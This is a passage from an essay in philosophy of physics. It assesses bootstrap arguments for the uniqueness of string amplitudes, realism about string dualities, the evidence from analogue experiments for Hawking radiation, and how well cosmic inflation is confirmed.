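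This is an impressive result from two assumptions, but one of them, minimal zeros, is strong. Cheung and colleagues call it their least conservative condition and say that extra zeros would not be inconsistent. They write down other formulas with the same masses and high-energy behaviour as Veneziano's but with zeros in different places. The argument excludes these formulas because they are less simple, but nobody has shown that amplitudes in nature have as few zeros as possible.

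The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, objects to the other assumption, ultrasoftness. Physicists already knew that strings have this property, and he calls it "sophistry" to derive strings from it. The charge is partly fair. Physicists have an independent reason to want soft collisions, since the usual quantum calculations for gravity break down at high energies, but that gives them no reason to expect amplitudes to fall faster than every power of the energy. Cheung answers that critics are free to reject an assumption and see what follows.

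An earlier uniqueness argument shows how such assumptions can fail. In 2016 Komargodski and three colleagues made a general conjecture about where the zeros of an amplitude lie and used it to argue for strings. Researchers later found many amplitudes that violate the conjecture.

### From supersymmetry to strings

Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, do not assume ultrasoftness or anything about zeros. They start from a relative of quantum chromodynamics that has as much supersymmetry as a theory without gravity can have. They then allow for unknown heavy particles, whose effects at low energies appear as a series of small corrections. Apart from a standard factor, the amplitude for two particles to scatter is

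F(s, t) = −g²/(st) + a₀ + a₁(s + t) + a₂(s² + t²) + b₂st + …

where g is the strength of the force and the other coefficients depend on the heavy particles.

Collisions with four particles (two going in and two coming out) leave these coefficients free. But six particles can interact through two such collisions in a row, and the amplitude for this contains products such as a₀². Supersymmetry relates the different six-particle amplitudes to one another. With one further condition, they are compatible only if

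g²a₂ = (2/5)a₀² and g²b₂ = (1/10)a₀²

and similar equations hold for later coefficients. In string theory, in suitable units, a₀ is g²π²/6 and a₂ is g²π⁴/90, which satisfy the equation for a₂ exactly.

Elvang and her colleagues then required that no probability be negative and that the amplitude not grow too fast at high energies. They calculated by computer that a₂/a₀ could then be at most 0.65802, in units set by the mass of the lightest heavy particle. The string theory value is π²/15, or about 0.65797.

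The further condition is about parity, or mirror reflection. It requires that the amplitude for six particles without spin contain no terms that change sign in a mirror. Without it the equations do not follow. Dividing one equation by the other shows that b₂/a₂ must be 1/4, which makes it easy to see what the condition excludes:

| Source of the corrections | b₂/a₂ |
|---|---|
| Open strings | 1/4 |
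| Exchange of one family of heavy particles | 0 |
| Particles of every spin, all with the same mass | 1 |
| Loops of heavy particles on the "Coulomb branch" | 1/2 |

The Coulomb branch is the same supersymmetric theory in a state where some of its particles have mass. It is an ordinary quantum field theory, and nobody thinks it is inconsistent. In his talk slides, *Bootstrapping Open and Closed Strings with Maximal Supersymmetry and Peculiar Parity*, Herderschee says that the parity condition is an assumption and that the excluded candidates are not inconsistent as quantum theories. Consistency alone therefore does not lead to strings here.

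In *Gravitational Effective Theories with Maximal Supersymmetry and a Peculiar Parity*, Berman, Caron-Huot and colleagues (2026) call the condition peculiar because it cannot apply to all the particles in the theory, and loops inevitably violate it. In string theory it holds at tree level because of the way strings move. Woit's complaint about ultrasoftness therefore partly applies here too, but this condition is much less obviously tailored to strings, since the tree-level amplitudes of force-carrying particles in the standard model also respect parity.

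### Proofs, near misses and gravity

The original evidence from supersymmetry was partly numerical, and a close numerical match can mislead. In *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*, Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for the smallest possible a₀ when the squared masses are equally spaced and certain other coefficients have their string values. The computed minimum differed from Veneziano's formula by only around 10^-4, but they constructed two amplitudes with a smaller a₀. Veneziano's formula became the unique minimum only when they added a string-like condition on high-energy behaviour.

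For the supersymmetric argument, proofs have now replaced the numerical evidence. *Six-point consistency and uniqueness of the Veneziano amplitude* (Sung, 2026) and *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) both prove that Veneziano's formula is unique under stated assumptions. Huang and colleagues consider six particles, two of which have the same momentum. The unknown parts of the six-particle amplitude then cancel, leaving an equation that involves only four-particle amplitudes. Only Veneziano's formula satisfies both this equation and the conditions on high-energy behaviour. Huang and colleagues do not have to assume that each mass has a limited number of spins, because that also follows.

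They still assume parity and list its origin as an open question. They also point out that solving the equation does not show that a consistent theory exists for larger numbers of particles. Similarly, in *Four-Point String Monodromy from Six-Point Supersymmetric Consistency*, Sheng (2026) describes the conditions in a related derivation as necessary, for up to six particles.

The result is weaker for gravity, the case that matters most. Berman and colleagues began with the most supersymmetric theory of gravity. Requiring its full symmetry, along with parity and positive probabilities, ruled out all corrections, including those from strings. They therefore required only a smaller symmetry, which tree-level strings have. The two main candidates that survived were the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude and an amplitude with particles of every even spin at a single mass.

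They excluded the second candidate by assuming that only finitely many spins occur at the lowest mass. If the squared mass there is 1, the residue has an unwanted infinity at t = 1, which only a particle of squared mass 2 can cancel. That particle introduces an infinity at t = 2, which requires a particle of squared mass 3, and so on through all the masses of the closed string. The assumption is reasonable, since infinitely many spins at one mass would allow effects to spread over unlimited distances. But Huang and colleagues confirmed that it does not follow from the equations for gravity, so it is an additional assumption.

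### Whether particles scatter at the smallest distances

All these arguments describe scattering, in which particles or strings cross flat space, collide and fly apart. Astrid Eichhorn works on asymptotic safety, an approach in which gravity remains a quantum field theory and its strength levels off at high energies. She told Wolchover that space-time at the smallest distances may be so far from flat that scattering amplitudes have no meaning. Latham Boyle, a physicist at the University of Edinburgh, also doubts that scattering has to make sense there.

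Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replies that any full theory of quantum gravity should predict the results of scattering in flat space. He seems to be right that a rival theory should make this prediction, since physicists could in principle fire two gravitons at each other from a great distance, through nearly flat space, and record what came out. But the prediction need not have the form that the bootstrap assumes. The tree-level approximation works only if the forces involved are weak, and a theory in which they are always strong might have no series of sharply defined particles to put into the argument.

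Wan and colleagues describe calculations for supersymmetric gravitons that avoid the tree-level approximation. In these calculations, the smallest possible value of a certain correction to gravity came close to the smallest value found in string theory. This is encouraging for string theorists, but Wan and colleagues' own counterexamples are a reason not to rely on a near match.

Maximal supersymmetry is a more serious limitation, because our universe does not have it. Experiments have not found even the simplest kind of supersymmetry. Pedro Vieira, who helped start this line of research, thinks that if strings are the only way to complete the most symmetrical theories, the same is probably true of the real world, but that this will be difficult or impossible to prove. For now, the claim about the real world is an extrapolation from theories that physicists chose because they are easier to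 calculate with.

### Unknown rivals and the premises

A uniqueness proof, unlike a failed search for alternatives, covers every theory that satisfies its premises, including those nobody has imagined. Kyle Stanford's worry about unconceived alternatives therefore does not apply to theories that satisfy those premises.

The worry about unknown rivals applies to the premises of an argument that rules rivals out, since a rival only has to violate one premise to escape it. The old argument for the ether failed in this way because it assumed that every wave needs a medium, and light turned out not to need one.

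How much a proof should change anyone's mind depends on how probable its premises were. Suppose a physicist gives the string formulas a probability of 10% and thinks there is a 40% chance that all the premises of Cheung's argument hold. These numbers are incompatible, because the premises imply the formulas and the formulas satisfy the premises, so the two should be equally probable. The proof doesn't determine whether she should raise the 10% to 40%, lower the 40% to 10%, or settle somewhere in between. If she had accepted the premises of ultrasoftness and minimal zeros mainly because strings have these properties, she should lower the 40%.

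The position is worse when the proof assumes maximal supersymmetry, because that premise is false of our universe. The proof alone therefore does not support the conclusion about our universe, and any support has to come from Vieira's analogy.

The proofs are still useful because they show which assumptions someone building a rival theory could drop. Cheung and Elvang both say they are not trying to show that string theory is inevitable. The researchers agree that the field would benefit from more alternatives, according to a *Science* report quoted in Slashdot's *After Empty Promises, Will String Theory Find New Uses?* (2026). Boyle doubts the results mean string theory has to be true, but he thinks they show there is something very special about it, and he would not be surprised to find it among the basic ingredients of nature.

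### What a realist about strings would believe

Even if experiments confirmed string theory's predictions, it would be unclear what a realist should believe, because string theory often has two or more descriptions that look completely different but make the same predictions. Physicists call this equivalence a duality.

Suppose one dimension of space is a circle of radius R. A string can move around the circle with n units of momentum, and it can also wrap around it w times, like a rubber band around a tube. In suitable units, these contribute

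(n/R)² + (wR)²

to the square of its mass. If R is 2, a string with n = 3 and w = 1 gets 2.25 + 4, or 6.25. If R is 1/2, a string with n = 1 and w = 3 gets 4 + 2.25, which is the same. Every string on the large circle has a partner like this on the small one, and the match extends to how the strings interact. No experiment could show whether the circle's radius is 2 or 1/2.

Other dualities go further. In one, a theory of strings and gravity is equivalent to a quantum field theory that has no gravity and fewer dimensions. If both descriptions are equally good, a realist cannot simply say that there are strings, or how many dimensions they move in.

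Some philosophers conclude that we should believe only what the dual descriptions have in common. Dawid and Franzmann (2025), in *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory*, propose instead to separate realism from claims about which objects exist. They hold that a realist believes the theory's full formal structure is approximately true, and that which objects it makes sense to speak of depends on how observers in our part of the universe can gain evidence. In their simple example from quantum mechanics, the same equations describe either a single system with four energy levels or two interacting systems with two levels each.

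This avoids an arbitrary choice between descriptions, but it may leave too little to believe. Dawid and Franzmann say that realist commitment expresses trust in a theory's viability, meaning its empirical adequacy, and van Fraassen could agree to that. They also claim that the formal structure is approximately true, which goes further but faces Newman's objection to structural realism.

The bootstrap results fit this kind of realism well because they are about formulas. Veneziano wrote his formula before anyone connected it with strings. A proof that it is unique would support a pattern of masses, spins and probabilities, but vibrating strings would remain one way of interpreting that pattern. Two different theories can also share a formula, as Sommerfeld's and Dirac's did for hydrogen's energy levels.

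"String" can also mean something much less controversial. The gluons that hold quarks together form narrow, stringy trails, which is why Veneziano's formula suited the strong force. Vieira points out that lines and other extended objects appear throughout quantum field theory, and he is not sure whether we should call them strings. Physicists already have good evidence for strings in this loose sense, but none yet that electrons and gravitons are strings too.

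## Hawking radiation and cosmic inflation: predictions beyond the tested range

Stephen Hawking's 1974 derivation of Hawking radiation, unlike string theory, adds no new objects to tested physics. Cosmic inflation adds a new field, but observations have already confirmed some of its predictions. Physicists who believe in Hawking radiation or inflation rely on tested principles under untested conditions, and it is unclear how much the evidence for those principles supports using them there.

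### How a black hole would glow

Without a complete quantum theory of gravity, Hawking treated gravity classically and everything else by quantum theory. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, describe the derivation, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A star collapses into a black hole, and general relativity gives the shape of space and time around it.
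2. A quantum field fills this space. Before the collapse the field is in its lowest-energy state, the vacuum, so it contains no particles.
3. Some waves in the field escape just before the horizon forms, which is the surface from which light cannot return. Gravity stretches these waves, and the later a wave reaches a distant observer, the more gravity has stretched it. The stretching grows exponentially.
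4. Whether a field contains particles depends on how its waves divide into positive and negative frequencies. The stretching mixes the two, so a distant observer finds particles in what began as a vacuum.

The particles have the same spread of energies as the glow of a warm object with temperature

T = ħκ / (2πck_B)

where κ is the strength of gravity at the horizon, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a black hole of mass M that does not rotate, κ is c⁴/(4GM), where G is Newton's constant, so

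T = ħc³ / (8πGMk_B)

For a black hole with the sun's mass, this gives 6.2 × 10^-8 kelvin, about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, is about 44 million times warmer, at 2.7 kelvin. Black holes that form from stars are heavier than the sun and therefore colder still. Only a black hole with less than about 60% of the Moon's mass would be warmer than the background. Such small black holes might have formed in the early universe, but *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (Balbinot and Fabbri, 2025) reports no evidence so far of radiation from any.

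### Energies that nobody has tested

The stretching in the third step creates what physicists call the trans-Planckian problem. When they trace the radiation back in time, they find that waves that escape later started at higher frequencies. For a black hole of the sun's mass, the original frequency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 20 millionths of a second that passes before the waves escape. Radiation that leaves only two thousandths of a second after the black hole forms therefore comes from waves above the Planck energy of about 10^19 GeV, where physicists expect quantum gravity to matter. For radiation that leaves after one second, William Unruh estimated an original energy e^100,000 times that of the whole universe, a factor with about 43,000 digits.

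Physicists have derived Hawking's result in several other ways, which shows that he did not simply make a mistake. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's measurements, because the derivations could all share the same false assumption.

A better response is to show that the unknown physics makes no difference. Physicists have done this for fluids. Very different fluids behave alike near their critical temperatures and pressures, and the theory that explains why molecular details don't matter in one fluid also explains why different fluids behave alike. Gryb and his colleagues judge three kinds of argument about black holes by this standard.

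One argument relies on Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Quantum field theory predicts that a detector accelerating through empty space will detect thermal radiation, and this prediction holds under some changes to physics at very high energies. A detector hovering just above a horizon should detect the same radiation. But nearly all the radiation that reaches a distant observer comes from waves that were above the Planck energy near the horizon, and the argument does not cover those waves.

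Another argument derives Hawking radiation from symmetries of the horizon. It is compatible with many kinds of unknown physics, but it assumes that the horizon stays smooth and has a definite position even for waves of the highest energies, which might not be true in quantum gravity.

The most realistic argument changes the relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength at very short wavelengths, to imitate the effects of quantum gravity, then repeats Hawking's calculation. Brout, Massar and colleagues (1995), in *Hawking Radiation Without Transplanckian Frequencies*, found that altering this part of the spectrum left the thermal radiation unchanged, though they did not settle what happens when gravity reacts to the waves. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold stated general conditions under which the result still holds. Gryb and colleagues object that these conditions allow only simple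 changes, whereas in some theories of quantum gravity very short wavelengths may not be well defined. They conclude that none of the three arguments is entirely convincing.

That seems right, but we also have good reason to expect the radiation. The derivation mainly requires that the shortest waves near the horizon be in their vacuum state for someone falling in. Space is only gently curved at the horizon of a large black hole, so a falling astronaut should notice nothing unusual there. This could still be false under an unknown theory, so Hawking radiation follows less securely from tested physics than gravitational waves did.

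### Horizons made of sound

In 1981 Unruh proposed studying the effect in moving fluids. In general relativity, physicists can describe the space around a black hole as if it were flowing inwards at a speed of √(2GM/r), where r is the distance from the centre. Light cannot escape from the region where this speed exceeds its own, which extends about 3 kilometres from the centre for a black hole with the sun's mass. Sound cannot travel upstream through a fluid that flows faster than sound, so the place where the flow reaches that speed is a horizon for sound. For waves that are long compared with the fluid's microscopic structure, the equations have the same form in both cases. The fluid should therefore emit phonons, the quantum particles of sound.

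Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, looked for this effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. They held about 8,000 rubidium atoms in a laser beam, used a second laser to create a sharp drop in energy, like a waterfall, and swept it along the gas. The gas flowed slower than sound on one side of the drop (0.23 millimetres per second, where the speed of sound was 0.52) and faster than sound on the other (0.90, where the speed of sound was 0.31).

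The phonons are too faint to distinguish directly from other disturbances in the gas. But Hawking's theory implies that they appear in pairs, one on each side of the horizon, and few other processes would link the two sides. Given the speeds above, the phonon outside should move away from the horizon at 0.29 millimetres per second and its partner inside at 0.59. A slight change in density at a point outside should therefore accompany a change inside, about twice as far from the horizon. The team repeated the experiment 7,400 times and found such a pattern.

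They also calculated from the flow that the temperature should be 0.35 billionths of a kelvin, colder than a black hole of the sun's mass. The strength of the correlations at different wavelengths agreed very well with a thermal spectrum at that temperature, with no parameters adjusted to fit the data.

Jeff Steinhauer, who led this work, had reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015). *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) reanalysed that evidence and raised severe doubts about it, and the 2018 experiment used much improved equipment. Later work on cold gases also tested whether the emission stays steady, according to *Circulation and operational sparsity of analogue Hawking radiation in rotating acoustic horizons* (2026). *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking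 Radiation* (2026) reports that other physicists have seen signs of the effect in optical fibres, where pulses of light create the horizon.

The gas has a version of the trans-Planckian problem, since the equations for long waves fail close to the horizon. But physicists know the exact equations for the atoms, so they can calculate the emission without relying on the comparison with black holes. Balbinot and Fabbri explain that Hawking's formula works well if the flow changes over distances that are long compared with the gas's microscopic length scale. If the flow changes in a sudden step, the formula gives an infinite temperature, whereas the real temperature has a limit. For some unusual flows, the formula gives no radiation, but the gas still emits phonons.

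Microscopic physics therefore sometimes matters. The corresponding length for a black hole is probably the Planck length, about 10^-33 centimetres, or roughly 10^38 times smaller than the horizon of a black hole with the sun's mass. If gravity resembles the gas in this respect, black holes would be well within the range where the formula works.

### Whether laboratory horizons support the claim about black holes

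Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm that black holes radiate. In their view, this requires both that the same equations describe the gas and the black hole, and that there are independent reasons to think the microscopic differences between them don't affect the radiation. They find these reasons in arguments like Unruh and Schützhold's, and think that seeing the effect in several different fluids would strengthen these arguments.

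Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, compares this with ordinary experiments, where scientists always have to ask whether a result holds only for the system in the laboratory or also for the wider class of systems that interests them.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument begs the question because it assumes that Hawking's equations describe real black holes, which nobody has been able to check. The experiments show only that anything these equations describe will radiate. Crowther and her colleagues agree that a test on one fluid can support a claim about other fluids, because physicists can check that the others obey the same equations. They add that Unruh and Schützhold's argument relies on a violation of relativity at the Planck scale, which other experiments have made unlikely.

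*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) argues in Bayesian terms that laboratory analogues can help confirm that black holes radiate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that Hawking's effect is generally insensitive to microscopic physics. If it is, the probability that black holes radiate is 90%, and if not, 50%, so the overall probability is 70%. Suppose also that the laboratory result was certain if the effect is insensitive and had a 50% chance otherwise. Seeing the result raises the probability of insensitivity to 67% and the probability that black holes radiate to 77%. Experiments on other fluids can raise the latter further, but never above 90%. Dardashti and his colleagues find this kind of limit in their own model.

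Crowther and colleagues answer that the calculation assumes a link between fluids and black holes. They compare it to studying thousands of people to find out whether the population of China, taken as a whole, has a mind. Someone who denies that minds depend only on how a system is organised will learn nothing about that question from studying the people. Similarly, in the example above, someone who doubts the link between fluids and black holes would give black holes the same probability of radiating whether or not the effect is insensitive in fluids, so the experiment would not change that probability.

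The charge of circularity is too strong against the Bayesian version, which assumes only that fluid behaviour is somewhat relevant to black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, also think the experiments can confirm the claim, but they treat the experiments as a familiar kind of argument from analogy.

Even so, the support is probably very small. Physicists already understood the gas well enough to expect the result. If the result had a 95% chance of occurring even without general insensitivity, observing it would raise the probability that black holes radiate only from 70% to 70.5%. The fluids also lack the most uncertain features of black holes. A black hole's horizon is part of space-time, so it may have quantum fluctuations of its own and will react to the radiation. Gryb and colleagues say that no existing analogue model deals explicitly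 with how these effects could change the radiation.

String theorists' calculation of black hole entropy is not a measurement either, so most of the case for Hawking radiation still comes from general relativity and quantum field theory.

### What inflation got right

Crowther and colleagues know of only two major predictions that could specifically test Hawking's method of combining quantum fields with curved space-time. One is Hawking radiation. The other, which astronomers have measured, is the pattern of density variations that inflation would have left in the early universe.

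In 1981 the physicist Alan Guth, while studying what certain theories of particle physics imply about the early universe, found that they could lead to a brief period of exponential expansion. He realised that this would solve two puzzles. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, even though distant regions never had time to exchange heat in the standard big bang model. Space is also very nearly flat, but any early curvature should have grown. If inflation stretched space by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26, the regions began close enough together to exchange heat, and the expansion reduced the effect of any curvature by a factor of about 10^52.

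In most versions of inflation, a field called the inflaton drives the expansion. Inflation would also have stretched the inflaton's tiny quantum fluctuations to astronomical size, turning them into the slight differences in density from which galaxies grew. Theorists worked out in the early 1980s that these differences should be nearly equally strong at all sizes, follow a bell curve and affect every kind of matter and radiation alike. Satellite measurements later confirmed these predictions, along with the flatness of space.

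Cosmologists measure how the strength of the variations changes with size by a number called the spectral index, which would be exactly 1 if they were equally strong at every size. Theorists generally expected a value slightly different from 1, because it would be hard to explain how inflation ended if the inflaton had not been changing at all. The Planck satellite's data gave 0.9649 ± 0.0042. At that value, variations a thousand times larger in size are about 27% stronger, if strength means the square of their height.

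These are novel predictions, so inflation has been tested. But they support inflation only to the extent that its rivals don't make them too. Some physicists propose that the universe slowly contracted before it expanded, which would also have made it flat and uniform. In another rival, string gas cosmology, the variations began as heat fluctuations in a gas of strings. Crowther and her colleagues note that this theory matches inflation's currently measurable predictions without using quantum fields in curved space-time, the method used to predict Hawking radiation. The measured pattern therefore supports that method only indirectly.

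### The gravitational waves that nobody has seen

Inflation should also have stretched quantum fluctuations of space-time into gravitational waves. These would have left a faint twisting pattern in the polarisation of the microwave background. Cosmologists describe the strength of these waves relative to the density variations by the ratio r.

In 2014 a team using the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole announced it had seen the pattern, with r at about 0.2, but the signal turned out to be consistent with dust in our galaxy. Planck's data later showed r is below 0.10, and by 2021 further observations from the South Pole had lowered the limit to 0.036.

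These limits have ruled out some of the simplest models. A model of inflation specifies the inflaton's potential, which is the energy of the field at each of its values. If the energy is proportional to the square of the field, and space expanded by a factor of e⁶⁰ between the origin of the variations we see and the end of inflation, the spectral index is 1 − 2/60, or 0.967, and r is 8/60, or 0.13, which is far above the limit. A model that Alexei Starobinsky proposed in 1980 gives the same spectral index, but its r is 12/60², or 0.003, which is far below the limit.

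The failure to find primordial gravitational waves counts much more against the simplest models of inflation than against inflation as a whole, because other versions can make r, the tensor-to-scalar ratio that measures the waves' strength, arbitrarily small. It also gives some support to theories with a slow contraction, which predict almost no such waves.

### Dawid's criteria applied to inflation

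Dawid cites inflation as a theory that many physicists have more confidence in than others think the data justify. In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), the philosopher William Wolf examined whether Dawid's three arguments could justify the extra confidence.

Wolf thinks inflation does very well at making unexpected connections, since it explains things Guth was not trying to explain, such as the uniformity of the universe, let alone the origin of galaxies. The no-alternatives argument is inconclusive because physicists are still working on theories in which the universe contracts before it expands. These theories often need changes to general relativity to turn the contraction into an expansion safely, and an extra field to get the right density variations. But inflation may need a very special starting state, which some critics consider just as serious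 a problem.

Wolf disagrees most with Dawid over the argument from past success. Dawid and McCoy argue that particle physicists' success with fields like the Higgs field, and cosmologists' success in applying general relativity to enormous distances, are both reasons to trust inflation. Wolf replies that physicists had stronger reasons in those earlier cases. Without the Higgs field or something similar, the standard model would have been inconsistent. In 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's unchanging universe was unstable, so anyone who applied general relativity to the whole universe had to expect it to expand or contract.

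Nothing comparable forces cosmologists to accept inflation. Without inflation, the big bang model fits the same observations if the universe simply began flat and uniform, with the right density variations. Such a beginning seems very unlikely, but nobody has found a well-defined way to calculate how unlikely. Wolf therefore sees inflation's explanations mainly as good reasons to pursue the theory.

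The distinction between what a tested theory requires and what would merely explain more is useful, but Wolf may be too strict about inflation. The bare big bang model, in which the universe simply began with the right variations, fits any spectral index equally well, whereas inflation led theorists to expect a value close to 1. The measured value is therefore ordinary evidence for inflation over the bare model, but not over rivals that also predict it.

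Wolf thinks finding primordial gravitational waves could greatly strengthen the case for inflation. Some rival theories can also produce such waves, so cosmologists would have to check that the waves have the properties inflation predicts.

### Hundreds of models and a handful of numbers

Even if inflation happened, cosmologists may never find out what drove it. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) notes that a well-known catalogue listed 118 models of inflation in 2014 and that an update lists 283. Many of these models fit the data, and researchers can now generate more automatically.

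The difficulty is that the observable variations all come from a short stretch of the inflaton's potential. Let V be the height of the curve there, V′ its slope and V″ the rate at which the slope changes. In units based on the Planck energy, and to a good approximation,

spectral index − 1 = 2V″/V − 3(V′/V)²

r = 8(V′/V)²

With a spectral index of 0.965 and r below 0.036, V″/V must be between about −0.018 and −0.011, so the potential curves downwards, like the top of a hill. The overall strength of the density variations relates the potential's height to its slope, but cosmologists cannot determine either separately until someone measures r. Even exact values for the height, slope and curvature would leave infinitely many possible curves that agree on this stretch and differ elsewhere.

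Ferreira and colleagues expect future experiments to improve the limits on r by little more than a factor of ten, because signals from our own galaxy contaminate the measurements. They call the resulting underdetermination permanent. The models' predictions differ, but they can be so close that no realistic observation would separate them.

Ferreira and his colleagues compare cosmology with the study of Brownian motion. In 1905 Einstein showed how to use Brownian motion to work out the size of molecules, but nobody could have discovered the structure of the atom this way. Physicists needed the thousands of precise spectral lines that atoms emit. Most models of inflation involve energies of very roughly 10^17 GeV, about ten trillion times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches, and Ferreira and his colleagues see no source of data in cosmology as rich as those lines.

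They find the same problem with dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, since its effects show up only across enormous distances. They are somewhat more hopeful about dark matter, because detectors on Earth might register its particles directly.

This underdetermination may not be permanent. In 1905 few people could have guessed how much physicists would learn about atoms from spectral lines, and a theory that unifies the known forces might single out one potential. Ferreira and his colleagues mention a version of inflation driven by the Higgs field, which would need no new field and makes a definite prediction for r that planned experiments might be able to test. Still, a realist cannot count on such advances, and today's data give no good reason to believe in any particular model.

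### Tested principles and rival models

Hawking radiation depends much more on tested principles than inflation does. Someone who accepts general relativity and quantum field theory needs to assume only that quantum gravity does not invalidate the calculation near the horizon. The formula for the temperature also has no adjustable constants, so theorists could not easily explain away a measurement that disagreed with it. Inflation needs a new field with a potential that theorists can choose freely. However, inflation has passed some tests, while Hawking's prediction for black holes has not yet passed any.

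The parts of inflationary theory that its rivals share are the most secure. In nearly all the rivals, the hot early universe was almost flat, with slight density variations of the measured kind, and the evidence for this is excellent. The claim that a burst of rapid expansion produced these conditions is less secure, because a few serious rivals contradict it. Claims about a particular inflaton are less secure still. If someone is 90% sure that inflation happened, and 100 incompatible models of it fit the data equally well, the average probability of those models is at most 0.9%.

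Many models also imply that inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new universes. Whether this happens usually depends on parts of the potential that astronomers cannot observe. The measured density variations therefore give this multiverse very little support, even if they are good evidence that inflation took place.
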